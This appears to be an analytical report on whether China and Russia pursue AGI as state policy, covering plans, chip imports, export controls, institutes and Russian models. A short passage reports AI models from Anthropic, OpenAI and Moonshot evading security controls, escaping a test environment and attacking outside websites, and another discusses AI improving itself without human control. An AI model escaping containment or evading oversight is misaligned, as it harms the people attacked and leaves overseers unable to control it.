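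### From a speech to the Five-Year Plan

Qian's main textual evidence of influence comes from comparing scientists' speeches with the 15th Five-Year Plan. In 2024 Zhou Bowen described the "fusion of generalist and expert" (通专融合) as a path to AGI. Two years later, the plan called for developing general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel. Qian says this wording "exactly mirrored" Zhou's thinking.

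The match is loose, because models developed in parallel can remain separate products, while Zhou wants to fuse general and specialist abilities. The pairing also predates 2024. In his March 2023 proposal, Liu Qingfeng had already asked for large models together with applications in education, medicine and office work. Planners could have taken the idea from him, from Zhou, or from companies selling both kinds of model.

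Qian's other example is weaker because Ya-Qin Zhang may have been repeating official vocabulary. Zhang said in 2025 that swarms of AI agents create collective intelligence (群体智能), and the plan uses the same Chinese term, usually translated as "swarm intelligence". But the State Council had already named swarm intelligence as a priority in 2017. Qian also reports that state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of "AI+", which is another way official language can enter scientists' speeches.

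Unusual wording is better evidence of influence because fewer people could have supplied it. In his January 2025 interview, Zhu said that general AI must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions driven by values. Eighteen months later, Chongqing's plan described general AI in similar terms, including the value-driven decisions, and used BIGAI's slogan. The plan doesn't mention Zhu, but another source for this combination seems unlikely. His ideas appear to have influenced policy most in a city that wanted its own institute, much as Beijing did when it agreed to fund BIGAI.

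## Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

Scientists and executives who talk to China's leaders disagree about how much AGI matters. Foreign analysts disagree just as much about what the leaders want, partly because they conflate having AGI as a goal with racing towards it. A state is racing only if it gives up other things it values, such as a domestic chip industry, to get there sooner.

### The competing readings

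The Jamestown Foundation calls AGI a "top-priority project" for the Party. It says the leadership pursues frontier research and diffusion together, because diffusion brings growth and political support, and breakthroughs free China from foreign suppliers. Hannas and Chang also describe AGI as a national goal. Their work on BIGAI and Wuhan is the best evidence for this view, because it covers institutes and projects as well as official wording.

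This view is hard to test, since almost any spending on AI would count as either research or diffusion. But in October 2025 the foundation predicted that officials would set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents. A year later there are many targets for compute and use. The clearest capability targets are in small research grants, such as those for world models.

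Chan thinks Beijing is not racing to AGI. He argues that Chinese policymakers doubt that today's methods lead to AGI, don't expect the first country to reach it to win everything, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. To support the second point, he quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has validated it. Yao works for a company, so this is only indirect evidence of what officials believe. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay from September 2025, also argues that China and the United States are not in a race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and physical products, partly because they cannot match American spending on compute.

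Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it. Qian also warns that Chinese laboratories may do work that leads to AGI without calling it that. If so, the government's silence about AGI is not a reliable indication of what they will build.

Chan names three indicators of a race, which are a better test than wording: whether Beijing imports as many advanced chips as it can, whether it centralises compute, and whether it stops companies from publishing their best models. The third has changed considerably since he wrote in February 2026.

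### Nvidia's H200 chips

Nvidia's H200 chip is better for training large models than Chinese alternatives, though it is no longer the company's best. In January 2026 the American government began to consider sales to China case by case. Chan argues that a government racing to AGI would have moved quickly to import as many H200s as possible.

Beijing has let in very few Nvidia H200 chips. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although more buyers had American licences (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to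 anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. It has not publicly explained why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Keeping those chips out sacrifices a lot of computing power. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about 600 exaflops at 16-bit precision. That is more than a quarter of China's official AI computing capacity in June 2026, if the official figure uses the same precision. Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. At the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

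This is the best evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI. It is weaker evidence against a long-term goal of AGI, because a government that expected the contest to last 15 years might accept slower progress now to have its own chip industry later.

The details of the import policy also complicate Chan's argument. In July, officials reportedly made an exception to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training better models, but told them to use Chinese chips where possible for inference, which means running finished models. James puts each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. A Chinese company could still train models on chips in a foreign data centre, so import figures understate the compute available to it.

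### Central control of compute

China is building a "Nationwide Integrated Compute Network". Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, describes it as a long-term project to make better use of scattered data centres, many of them in inland provinces. In February Chan saw no sign that the government was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

The import decisions suggest that Beijing was still not racing to AGI in November. Officials let several competing companies have about 10,000 H200s each, whereas a government in a race would have put them all in one cluster. However, import licences give officials a say over which companies get the best chips and what they use them for, so Beijing already has a way to favour one project if it decides to race.

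### Open-weight models

Chan also reasoned that a racing state would want its companies to keep their best models closed, to protect its advantage. In February, leading Chinese laboratories were still publishing the weights of their most powerful models.

By the summer, officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models and had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to discuss them, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later in July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. Some observers thought this settled the matter, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

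On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to send a large model's weights or core code abroad if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developers used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
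- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The largest released Chinese models had used only about a fifth of the compute in the first condition, but four already had more than 2 trillion parameters, and many more would probably follow. Alibaba wants to develop models with 5–10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

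This looks like the shift Chan said would be worth noticing, but the exemptions are very broad. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, and technology that is already public would need none. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The same proposal covers solar panels and biotechnology, which suggests officials see AI partly as one more industry with valuable technology to protect.

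According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, although the controls were still a draft on 17 November. A state broadcaster's account, cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing within a week of the announcement. Thorbecke seems right, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear it can shut off open models but is not doing so.

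In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without weights. Alibaba may have been anticipating the proposed export rules, worrying about hackers or trying to sell access. If the state repeatedly refused licences for open releases, that would be much better evidence of a race.

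### What private companies want

Many of the Chinese companies that build large models say openly that they want AGI. Chan and Qian collect statements from their leaders.

| Company | Leader | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | "Our destination is AGI", through work on mathematics and code, language, and multimodal AI |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) | Human-level AGI, followed by superintelligence that improves itself |
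| Zhipu | Zhang Peng | To explore what AGI is, not only to make money |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | AGI as the "moonshot" in the company's name |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | AGI through multimodal models |

Wu's statement is the clearest, because he defines AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. The others could mean something weaker by AGI. All five have commercial reasons to sound ambitious, and Zhang made some of his remarks shortly before Zhipu went public. According to Qian, MiniMax's Chinese peers widely see it as a purely commercial company with no interest in AGI, despite what its founder says.

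The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's confidence as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers AGI attainable. This doesn't follow, because Wu was presenting his own company's strategy. A government can let companies pursue AGI, and even admire them for it, without sharing their expectations.

State involvement varies by company. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, while Zhipu raised money in 2025 from investors owned by local governments, including those of Hangzhou and Zhuhai. The founders' access to national leaders is easier to see. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder, Yan, to a meeting in early 2026, weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong.

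Officials have also shown that they can block a company's plans. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Chip licences and the new export register also let officials control what companies buy and sell. None of these controls gives a company a research goal, as the American army did when it decided what DuPont would build at Hanford. These companies appear to have chosen to pursue AGI themselves.

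### Automated research under other names

Qian bases the warning about unlabelled work on two examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research in September 2025 on AI agents that use software tools. Its system records what the agents do and feeds the records straight back into training, which the institute calls a "self-evolving closed loop". The institute also says the system discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of the new code added to the company's shared codebase.

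Both organisations were describing their own work, and neither figure shows how much faster their research became. For about a decade, researchers have used computers to search for new architectures, and a long list of designs is useful only if some of them beat existing ones in large models. A high share of AI-written code could include a lot of routine work, with people still choosing the experiments and judging the results. A laboratory would provide more convincing evidence by showing that automation had let it train an equally good model with fewer researchers or less compute.

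Even so, anyone who searches Chinese documents for "AGI" could miss such work. Qian argues that, by most technical readings, both organisations are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term. The institute instead presented its research in terms of agents and the state's "AI+" targets.

The examples are weaker evidence of what the government intends. Any software company has good reason to automate coding, whatever it thinks of AGI. The state may therefore be paying for steps towards AGI that no senior official has recognised as such.

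### China and the five marks

| Mark | Best evidence that China has it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | The 15th Five-Year Plan's phrase on exploring paths to general AI | A definition that excludes ordinary advanced AI |
| Dedicated institution | BIGAI, with smaller institutes elsewhere | A national body in charge of AGI |
| Earmarked money | Beijing city's support for BIGAI | A published central budget for AGI |
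| Central control | Import licences for H200s | Any known case of officials pooling chips or scientists for AGI |
| Checkable milestone | Success rates in grants for world models | A national target for AGI itself |

China clearly has only the second of the five marks, and only on the scale of a laboratory, though it has parts of the other four. The lack of central control matters most, because chips are scarce and a government racing to AGI would have to take them from other users.

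The Jamestown Foundation is therefore right that the Chinese state supports AGI research, but its description of a "single, state-directed project" is greatly exaggerated. The known facts better fit a looser arrangement, in which cities and ministries fund several approaches while private companies do most of the frontier work.

### Could there be a secret programme?

The five marks can be checked only against public information. Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding a Manhattan-style project, partly because officials talk openly about general AI. In January 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry published a report that explicitly discusses AGI. Chan adds that a government hiding such a project would probably stop company leaders from using the term so often. This argument is only moderately convincing, because a secret project could run alongside an industry that talks openly about AGI,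 and that talk could even help conceal it.

Physical traces would be better evidence, and a larger project would leave more visible ones. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the draft export rules, would take about 32,000 H200s three months if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. At the unofficial prices of late October, the servers would cost about $3.6 billion. A state could afford that, but a buyer of this size would probably be noticed in such a tight market. The project could avoid foreign sellers by using Chinese chips, but it would then have to take them from domestic companies that are already short of compute.

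The same project would be harder to identify from its electricity use. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, it would need about 45 megawatts and could easily pass for an ordinary data centre. A project ten times larger would need about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellite images could show the buildings and power lines, but not who was using the computers.

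The staff of a secret project might be harder to hide. Chinese companies compete for the people who know how to train the best models, and would notice if several of them left and stopped publishing. Chinese laboratories still release capable models every few months, often with detailed technical reports. Yao, who left OpenAI for Tencent, was still speaking at public events in November 2026. One scientist's movements prove little, but a large secret project would probably need many people like him.

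None of the analysts in this dispute reports such traces. The chips in Hong Kong are also evidence against a large secret project. A project with Xi's backing could presumably have got some of them across the border, unless its leaders distrusted American hardware. A small secret project is much harder to rule out. China may also well be doing classified military work on AI that has little to do with AGI.

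### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

Chinese officials have since put more emphasis on control. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the October proposal would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also offered, in its published answers, to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards.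 Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models.

Webster traces the official pairing of development with security to a 2014 speech by Xi. The draft export bans on AI tools for cyberattacks are a more concrete change, but they would restrict particular uses of AI without slowing the development of more capable models.

Beijing does not appear to have replied directly to the American debate about slowing frontier AI, but its chip policy suggests that it was not racing. Autumn 2026 would have been an excellent time to speed up, since some of China's American rivals were discussing whether to slow down. About 600,000 H200 chips were already in Hong Kong, but Beijing still did not approve large-scale imports.

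## How has Russia made general AI part of state policy?

Strong AI became an official research aim in Russia in October 2019, when Vladimir Putin approved the country's first national AI strategy, available in English as CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy uses "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" to mean the same thing, an AI that could, "like a person", solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. It contrasts this with "weak" AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems.

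China's national plans don't compare AI with people in this way. Russia's description does, but it doesn't specify how well the system must perform. A machine could therefore meet it by attempting as many kinds of task as a person, even if it did most of them badly.

The strategy requires basic research to aim at new scientific results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence", and names three priorities for this research:

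- simulating how living things make decisions, including collectives such as a bee swarm or an ant hill;
- systems that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives;
- systems that break a difficult task into parts and find a solution without help.

Developers of ordinary AI agents now routinely work on the last two priorities, so a laboratory could follow these priorities closely without trying to match human abilities. The document also lists methods that might serve strong AI but have commercial uses of their own, such as automatic machine learning and the automatic design of physical objects.

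Russia's AI strategy sets no deadline for strong AI and earmarks no money for it. Putin told the government to fund the strategy in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030, but support for basic research was to come mainly through existing channels. The research targets for 2024 were "significant" increases in scientific articles and citations, in registered inventions and similar results, and in applied products. The 2030 goals cover software, microprocessors, datasets and education.

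In 2021 the government approved a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" to carry out the strategy. According to *National strategy* on Russia's national AI portal, the project had 24.1 billion roubles from the state budget (about $330 million at the time) and 5.1 billion from other sources. The portal does not list a separate sum for strong AI.

### The 2024 revision

Putin announced a new edition of the strategy in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. He said it would, "first of all", broaden research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed it in February 2024. The state news agency TASS counted about 40 pages of changes and quoted a passage on new challenges created by foreign sanctions.

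The revised strategy formally defines strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The definition is close to the 2019 description, which was roughly AI that can do various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions by itself. AI in general is defined as getting results "close or even superior to" those of a person on intellectual tasks, in the English version by Avetisyan (2024) in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. By these definitions, strong AI differs from ordinary AI mainly in its breadth and independence, since ordinary AI may also outperform people at a particular task.

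Officials also added new measures of progress, which *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) lists as supercomputer power, AI's contribution to economic growth, the size of the market for AI services, research publications, workforce skills, public trust and business use of AI. None of these would show whether Russia was getting closer to strong AI.

The government expected the revised strategy to benefit the economy by as much as 11.2 trillion roubles (about $125 billion at the time), according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). This benefit was supposed to come from introducing AI across the economy, which wouldn't require strong AI.

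### From a "global race" to a plan for adoption

In December 2024, Putin spoke at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by Sber, Russia's largest bank. He said that a growing number of experts expected progress in machine reasoning to lead to strong AI "in the foreseeable future", according to the transcript in the President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). He described strong AI as technologies that "will surpass humans in key activities", which is a higher bar than the strategy's definition, which requires only human-like breadth.

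Putin then told his audience that Russians had a duty to act as "equal participants in the global race to create a strong artificial intelligence". Xi Jinping did not mention general AI in either of his Politburo speeches on AI, so Putin's remark is the clearest public commitment to the goal by either leader.

However, his reason was closer to the usual case for sovereign AI. He argued that the people who build AI give it their own values, language and view of history, so Russia must build its own to protect its "worldview sovereignty". He devoted much of the speech to everyday uses, including a Sber model that sorted the public's questions for his annual call-in programme. He set no budget or deadline for strong AI.

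On 26 February 2026, Putin created a presidential commission on AI. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* reports that the commission coordinates ministries, regions and the central bank, and develops measures to secure Russia's "technological leadership". These measures cover foundation models (another term for large models), computing capacity, electronics and electricity. TASS does not list strong AI among the commission's tasks.

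The commission therefore already existed when Putin met officials and technology companies at the Kremlin in April. There he ordered a national plan to bring AI into all key sectors by 2030. He also told the government to work out how the state, state corporations and private companies would share the cost, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). Ministers would have to report regularly and publicly on their use of AI. The reporting requirement gives them a strong reason to adopt AI but no reason to fund research that might take decades.

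This has produced few public results so far. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed "approving a national action plan", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, so the plan still had not been approved more than seven months after the April meeting. He also proposed extending the strategy to 2036. The commission does not appear to have published a research programme or a funding model.

In the same speech Putin revised his best-known remark on AI, made to schoolchildren in 2017, that whoever led in AI would become ruler of the world. He now said that having even the latest generation of AI "does not guarantee technological superiority". He also wanted the economy and public services reorganised so that people and autonomous systems could work together, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026).

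This position is much closer to Gong Ke and Ren Zhengfei's emphasis on using AI than to Zhu Song-Chun's belief that the first country with AGI will have a decisive advantage. It is also convenient for a country that trails the leaders, though the economic case for it is strong anyway.

### The organisations involved

In Russia, a bank, several universities and some coordinating bodies work on general AI. Most of these organisations also do more ordinary work.

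| Body | Who runs or funds it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission (2026) | Officials, companies and experts under Putin | Coordinating AI policy |
| AI Development Centre (2025) | The government, through its Analytical Center | Finding successful uses of AI and repeating them elsewhere |
| State-selected research centres (13 in 2026) | Federal grants, with work for industrial partners | Basic and applied research |
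| Sber | The state, which owns just over half of the bank | The GigaChat models and their use in business |
| AIRI (2021) | A non-profit institute with Sber's backing | Basic research on AI |
| AI Alliance (2019) | Large Russian companies, including Sber | Joint projects, standards and codes of ethics |

Sber is the most important of these for general AI. In a 2021 article, the philosopher David Dubrovsky credited the bank with a "leading role" in organising a research programme on general AI, which he considered strategically important for Russia. State ownership gives officials influence over the bank, but Sber is also a business and can justify most of its AI spending by what it earns or saves.

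The AI Development Centre has the most misleading name, because its job is to spread the use of AI. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversees it, says it should make the results of AI available to all Russians, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government*. This work doesn't depend on a belief in strong AI.

The state has chosen the research centres in several rounds. Russia's Ministry of Economic Development, in slides from 2026, counts six centres from the second round, which work on fields such as transport and health, and seven from the third, which do basic research. According to HSE University's *AI Research Centre*, the seven winners of the third round, in June 2025, were:

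- the Higher School of Economics (HSE), Lomonosov Moscow State University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology;
- Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow;
- the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences;
- Innopolis University in Tatarstan;
- ITMO University in St Petersburg.

ITMO is the only one known to have put "strong AI" in a centre's title. Its researchers have published work under the centre's name, "Strong AI in Industry", including software that chooses and tunes machine-learning models automatically. This fits the 2019 strategy, which listed automatic machine learning among the methods for developing strong AI. But a factory could use such software to predict when a pump will fail, so the title is weak evidence that the centre is trying to build a human-level system.

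HSE University uses the term "strong AI" just as loosely. Its new centre studies how to make large models cheaper to train, run and adapt. HSE's *Research Directions* says the centre also aims to "create conditions for the development of strong artificial intelligence". Cheaper training would help a company with a chatbot as much as anyone trying to build AGI.

### A foresight study for a national programme

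The main link between the strategy and the laboratories is a foresight study, a structured attempt to identify the research that will matter most in future. HSE and Sber carried it out between February and May 2024. More than 50 experts from science, business and government took part, and HSE University supplied the method. Its steps were roughly these:

1. Software searched research articles and market reports for topics of growing importance.
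2. The organisers interviewed scientists who had published at the best conferences.
3. They surveyed leading Russian researchers.
4. Groups of experts met to draw up lists of research tasks.
5. A final survey and meeting ranked the tasks.

The organisers also had a language model answer questions about speeches by figures such as Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI* (Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh, 2025) describes this step and calls the Russian and global research agendas "very close". The study was therefore partly meant to find out what the rest of the field was doing. It doesn't propose a separate Russian route to AGI of the kind Zhu has proposed for China.

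The result was a list of 127 research tasks in 37 groups. One of the broad areas, "Elements of AGI", covers reasoning, embodied AI, models of the brain and mind, and "hybrid" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and stores of knowledge. Other areas include data, computing and narrow AI.

Maxim Kolesnikov, a deputy minister of economic development, said that this list would be the basis of a single national programme, the Unified Research and Development Programme in the Field of AI. The government also wanted the Academy of Sciences to use the list from 2025 when choosing exploratory research and assessing applications. Universities that applied for the third round of centres had to propose basic research on the list's priority topics.

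The ministry's slides list five areas from the study in which the seven new centres do basic research, including "elements of 'strong' AI". A reader can trace the idea of "strong" AI from a presidential decree to an expert study and then to the terms of a grant, which is harder to do for China's Five-Year Plan.

There is much less public evidence of the single programme. In November 2025, Sokolov and colleagues still expected the study to help identify its structure and priorities. The ministry's slides list the national strategy and a January 2026 presidential order to use foresight results, but no unified programme. The government may have dropped the idea, delayed it or decided that the list was enough.

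The third-round grants also run only from 2025 to 2026, according to the slides. Two years is long enough to publish papers and build a prototype, but very short for research on strong AI. A centre that expects to reapply soon has good reason to choose projects that produce quick results.

### What Russian scientists expect

In his December 2024 speech, Putin named three Russian researchers: Yevgeny Burnayev of Skoltech, Alexander Gasnikov of Innopolis University and Ivan Oseledets of AIRI. He also proposed an international foresight study. In November 2025, the AI Alliance published the results of such a study as *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* ("Horizons of Artificial Intelligence", 2025). More than 270 scientists from 36 countries contributed, in sessions held in cities including St Petersburg, Shanghai and Havana.

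The Alliance thanks Oseledets and two others for their work on the chapter about elements of AGI. The chapter reports the contributors' consensus, so it is only indirect evidence of Oseledets's own views. The contributors agreed that the definition of AGI was still changing. They expected progress to come from several lines of research gradually merging rather than from a single leap. They expected the fastest progress over the next three to five years in agents and in systems that keep learning, and thought brain models and hybrid AI would take longer.

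Like many Chinese critics of language models, they also thought that making the models larger had exposed basic limits, such as false statements, difficulty checking their own reasoning, and high cost. Their practical test for the field is whether a system can solve hard problems in science, medicine or engineering with limited data and resources, while remaining safe. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but a narrow system could pass part of it, as programs that predict protein shapes have shown.

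The chapter on algorithms and mathematics, for which the Alliance thanks Gasnikov and two others, is more optimistic. It says that "scaling laws" show language models surpassing people at many cognitive tasks once the models reach a certain level. This overstates what the laws show, because they describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add data and compute, and don't compare models with people.

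The same chapter predicts that AI systems will improve themselves without constant human control, which will speed up progress. This is close to recursive self-improvement, although the prediction appears outside the AGI chapter. A search for "AGI" or "strong AI" could therefore miss some of the most relevant Russian work, as it could for some Chinese laboratories.

The two chapters differ mainly over how much current methods can achieve. If Gasnikov's chapter is right, Russia would do best to train larger models and automate research, both of which need a lot of compute. The AGI chapter gives more reason to fund new methods, which a country short of advanced chips could at least test on a small scale.

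### "Not a race for AGI"

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sber's management board, told a Chinese technology outlet that current models could not set their own goals, so "the task here is not a race for AGI". He said the aim was "practical, hands-on" AI, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026).

Vedyakhin had just been discussing industry and healthcare, where mistakes have serious consequences, so his remark contradicts Putin's call to join the global race a little less than it seems to. He wanted agents to be reliable on routine work before anyone let them run critical infrastructure. Sber was already letting agents act with some autonomy, and he said it had issued a loan to a company at the end of 2025 without any employee taking part. A bank can do this while supporting basic research on AGI elsewhere.

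Vedyakhin and Zhu both think that language models cannot set their own goals. Zhu sees this as the main reason to do research on AGI, whereas Vedyakhin sees it as a reason to concentrate on something else. Vedyakhin's priorities matter more than those of an ordinary executive because Sber is probably the Russian organisation best placed to lead an AGI programme.

The Ministry of Economic Development is also more modest than Putin was in 2024. In its slides, it divides countries into leaders (only the United States and China), countries with their own AI, and consumers. It puts Russia in the second group, with India, Japan, South Korea and EU countries, and describes this group as trying to catch up. It hopes that Russia will eventually become a leader.

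### Russia and the five marks

Russia clearly has only one of the marks, a stated goal. A presidential decree names the creation of strong AI as an aim of basic research, and the 2019 description is specific enough to exclude narrow systems. This goal goes further than China's Five-Year Plan, which only calls for exploring paths to general AI. But strong AI is one aim among many in the Russian strategy, and the leadership has emphasised it less since 2024.

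Russia has no equivalent of BIGAI, the Beijing institute dedicated to general AI. ITMO's centre comes closest in name, but its work on industrial software would be useful even if the government gave up on strong AI. AIRI and the other research centres also study many other subjects.

The evidence that Russia has earmarked money for general AI is also weak. The third-round centres receive grants partly for "elements of 'strong' AI", but this is one of five areas, and the ministry's slides do not show how much each area receives. The 24.1 billion roubles for the 2021 federal project covered AI as a whole.

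Central control is harder to judge because the presidential commission is so new. It brings ministries and companies together under Putin, and its work includes computing capacity and electricity. It could come to decide which projects get scarce chips. No public source shows it allocating chips for strong AI or moving scientists between institutions.

The strategy also has no milestone that an outsider could check. Officials could add one, such as a particular score on a named test by a given year, if they extend the strategy to 2036. Putin's November proposals covered sovereign models, wider use of AI and limits on what AI agents may do without supervision.

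## What has Russia's effort produced, and what limits it?

Russia's two main developers of large models are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Both have published models that they say they trained from scratch. The best of these perform about as well as Chinese models from late 2025.

### GigaChat and Alice

A developer can take a foreign open-weight model and keep training it on Russian text instead of training one from scratch. This is cheaper because it avoids most of pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most compute. *Ruadapt* (Tihomirov and Chernyshev, 2025) describes a low-cost way for researchers to adapt models such as Alibaba's Qwen to Russian.

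Sber trains its GigaChat models from scratch. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the early ones as the first collection designed and pre-trained specifically for Russian. Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, says the bank trained its models without other developers' open architectures, according to CNews' *В России вслед за суверенным Рунетом создадут суверенный ИИ* (2026). That is no longer quite true, because recent GigaChat models use multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek published in 2024. Frolov also says Sber trains on a lot of English text because most of the world's information is in English.

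| Model | Released | Starting point | Parameters in total | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra (Sber) | Late 2025 | From scratch | 702 billion | 36 billion |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | By August 2026 | Sber's own base model | 432 billion | 28 billion |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | October 2025 | Open-source weights | Hundreds of billions | Not known |
| Alice AI Foundation (Yandex) | September 2026 | From scratch | 80 billion | 3 billion |

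These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the last column is a better guide to how much compute they need.

The origin of Yandex's model is more disputed. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* says the company started Alice AI LLM from open-source weights and then ran full pre-training on its own data. In July 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, claimed that Yandex had only fine-tuned Qwen, which Yandex denied. Gref's description was probably unfair, because full pre-training changes a model much more than fine-tuning does, but a model that started from someone else's weights was not trained from scratch.

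Two months later Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, which it says has no foreign components, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026). This base model needs further training before it can work as an assistant. Outside estimates of the training cost range from 150 million to 4 billion roubles (about $2–50 million at 80 roubles to the dollar). A Sber spokesperson responded that there were already many models of this size and that larger ones determined a country's place in the AI race.

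The companies are also competing for a legal label. Under a law that Putin signed in July 2026, a "sovereign" model must come entirely from a Russian developer and use no foreign components, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source parts. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о разработке суверенной языковой модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* reports that developers may train a sovereign model only on datasets compiled in Russia. GigaChat could presumably qualify if English text counts as Russian data once Sber has compiled it. The government will not start to register models until March 2027, so until then companies are using "sovereign" only as a marketing term.

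### Test results

Sber publishes GigaChat's weights, so outsiders with enough chips can check its scores. The results below come from Sber's own description of *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Working through a command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
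| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Tasks in Russian (MERA Text) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GigaChat has improved a lot at programming, and its overall result is close to DeepSeek's. But several of the 15 tests are in Russian, which favours GigaChat, and the DeepSeek model it was compared with, V3.2, dates from December 2025. Sber compared its base model with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash but left V4 out of the comparison of finished models. It also didn't report scores on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3, the tests on which the best American models have recently improved most.

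There is little independent evidence of how well Russian models perform. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, expected the first open GigaChat models to struggle against other small open-weight models, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor. Researchers at ITMO University studied 16 Russian models and told Inc. Russia that domestic models held the top six places on SLAVA, a test with 14,000 questions about Russia. The test mostly measures local knowledge, so it is weak evidence of their ability in science or programming. Yandex's main figure is its own claim, reported in www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026), that Alice AI LLM Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, in 56% of business tasks.

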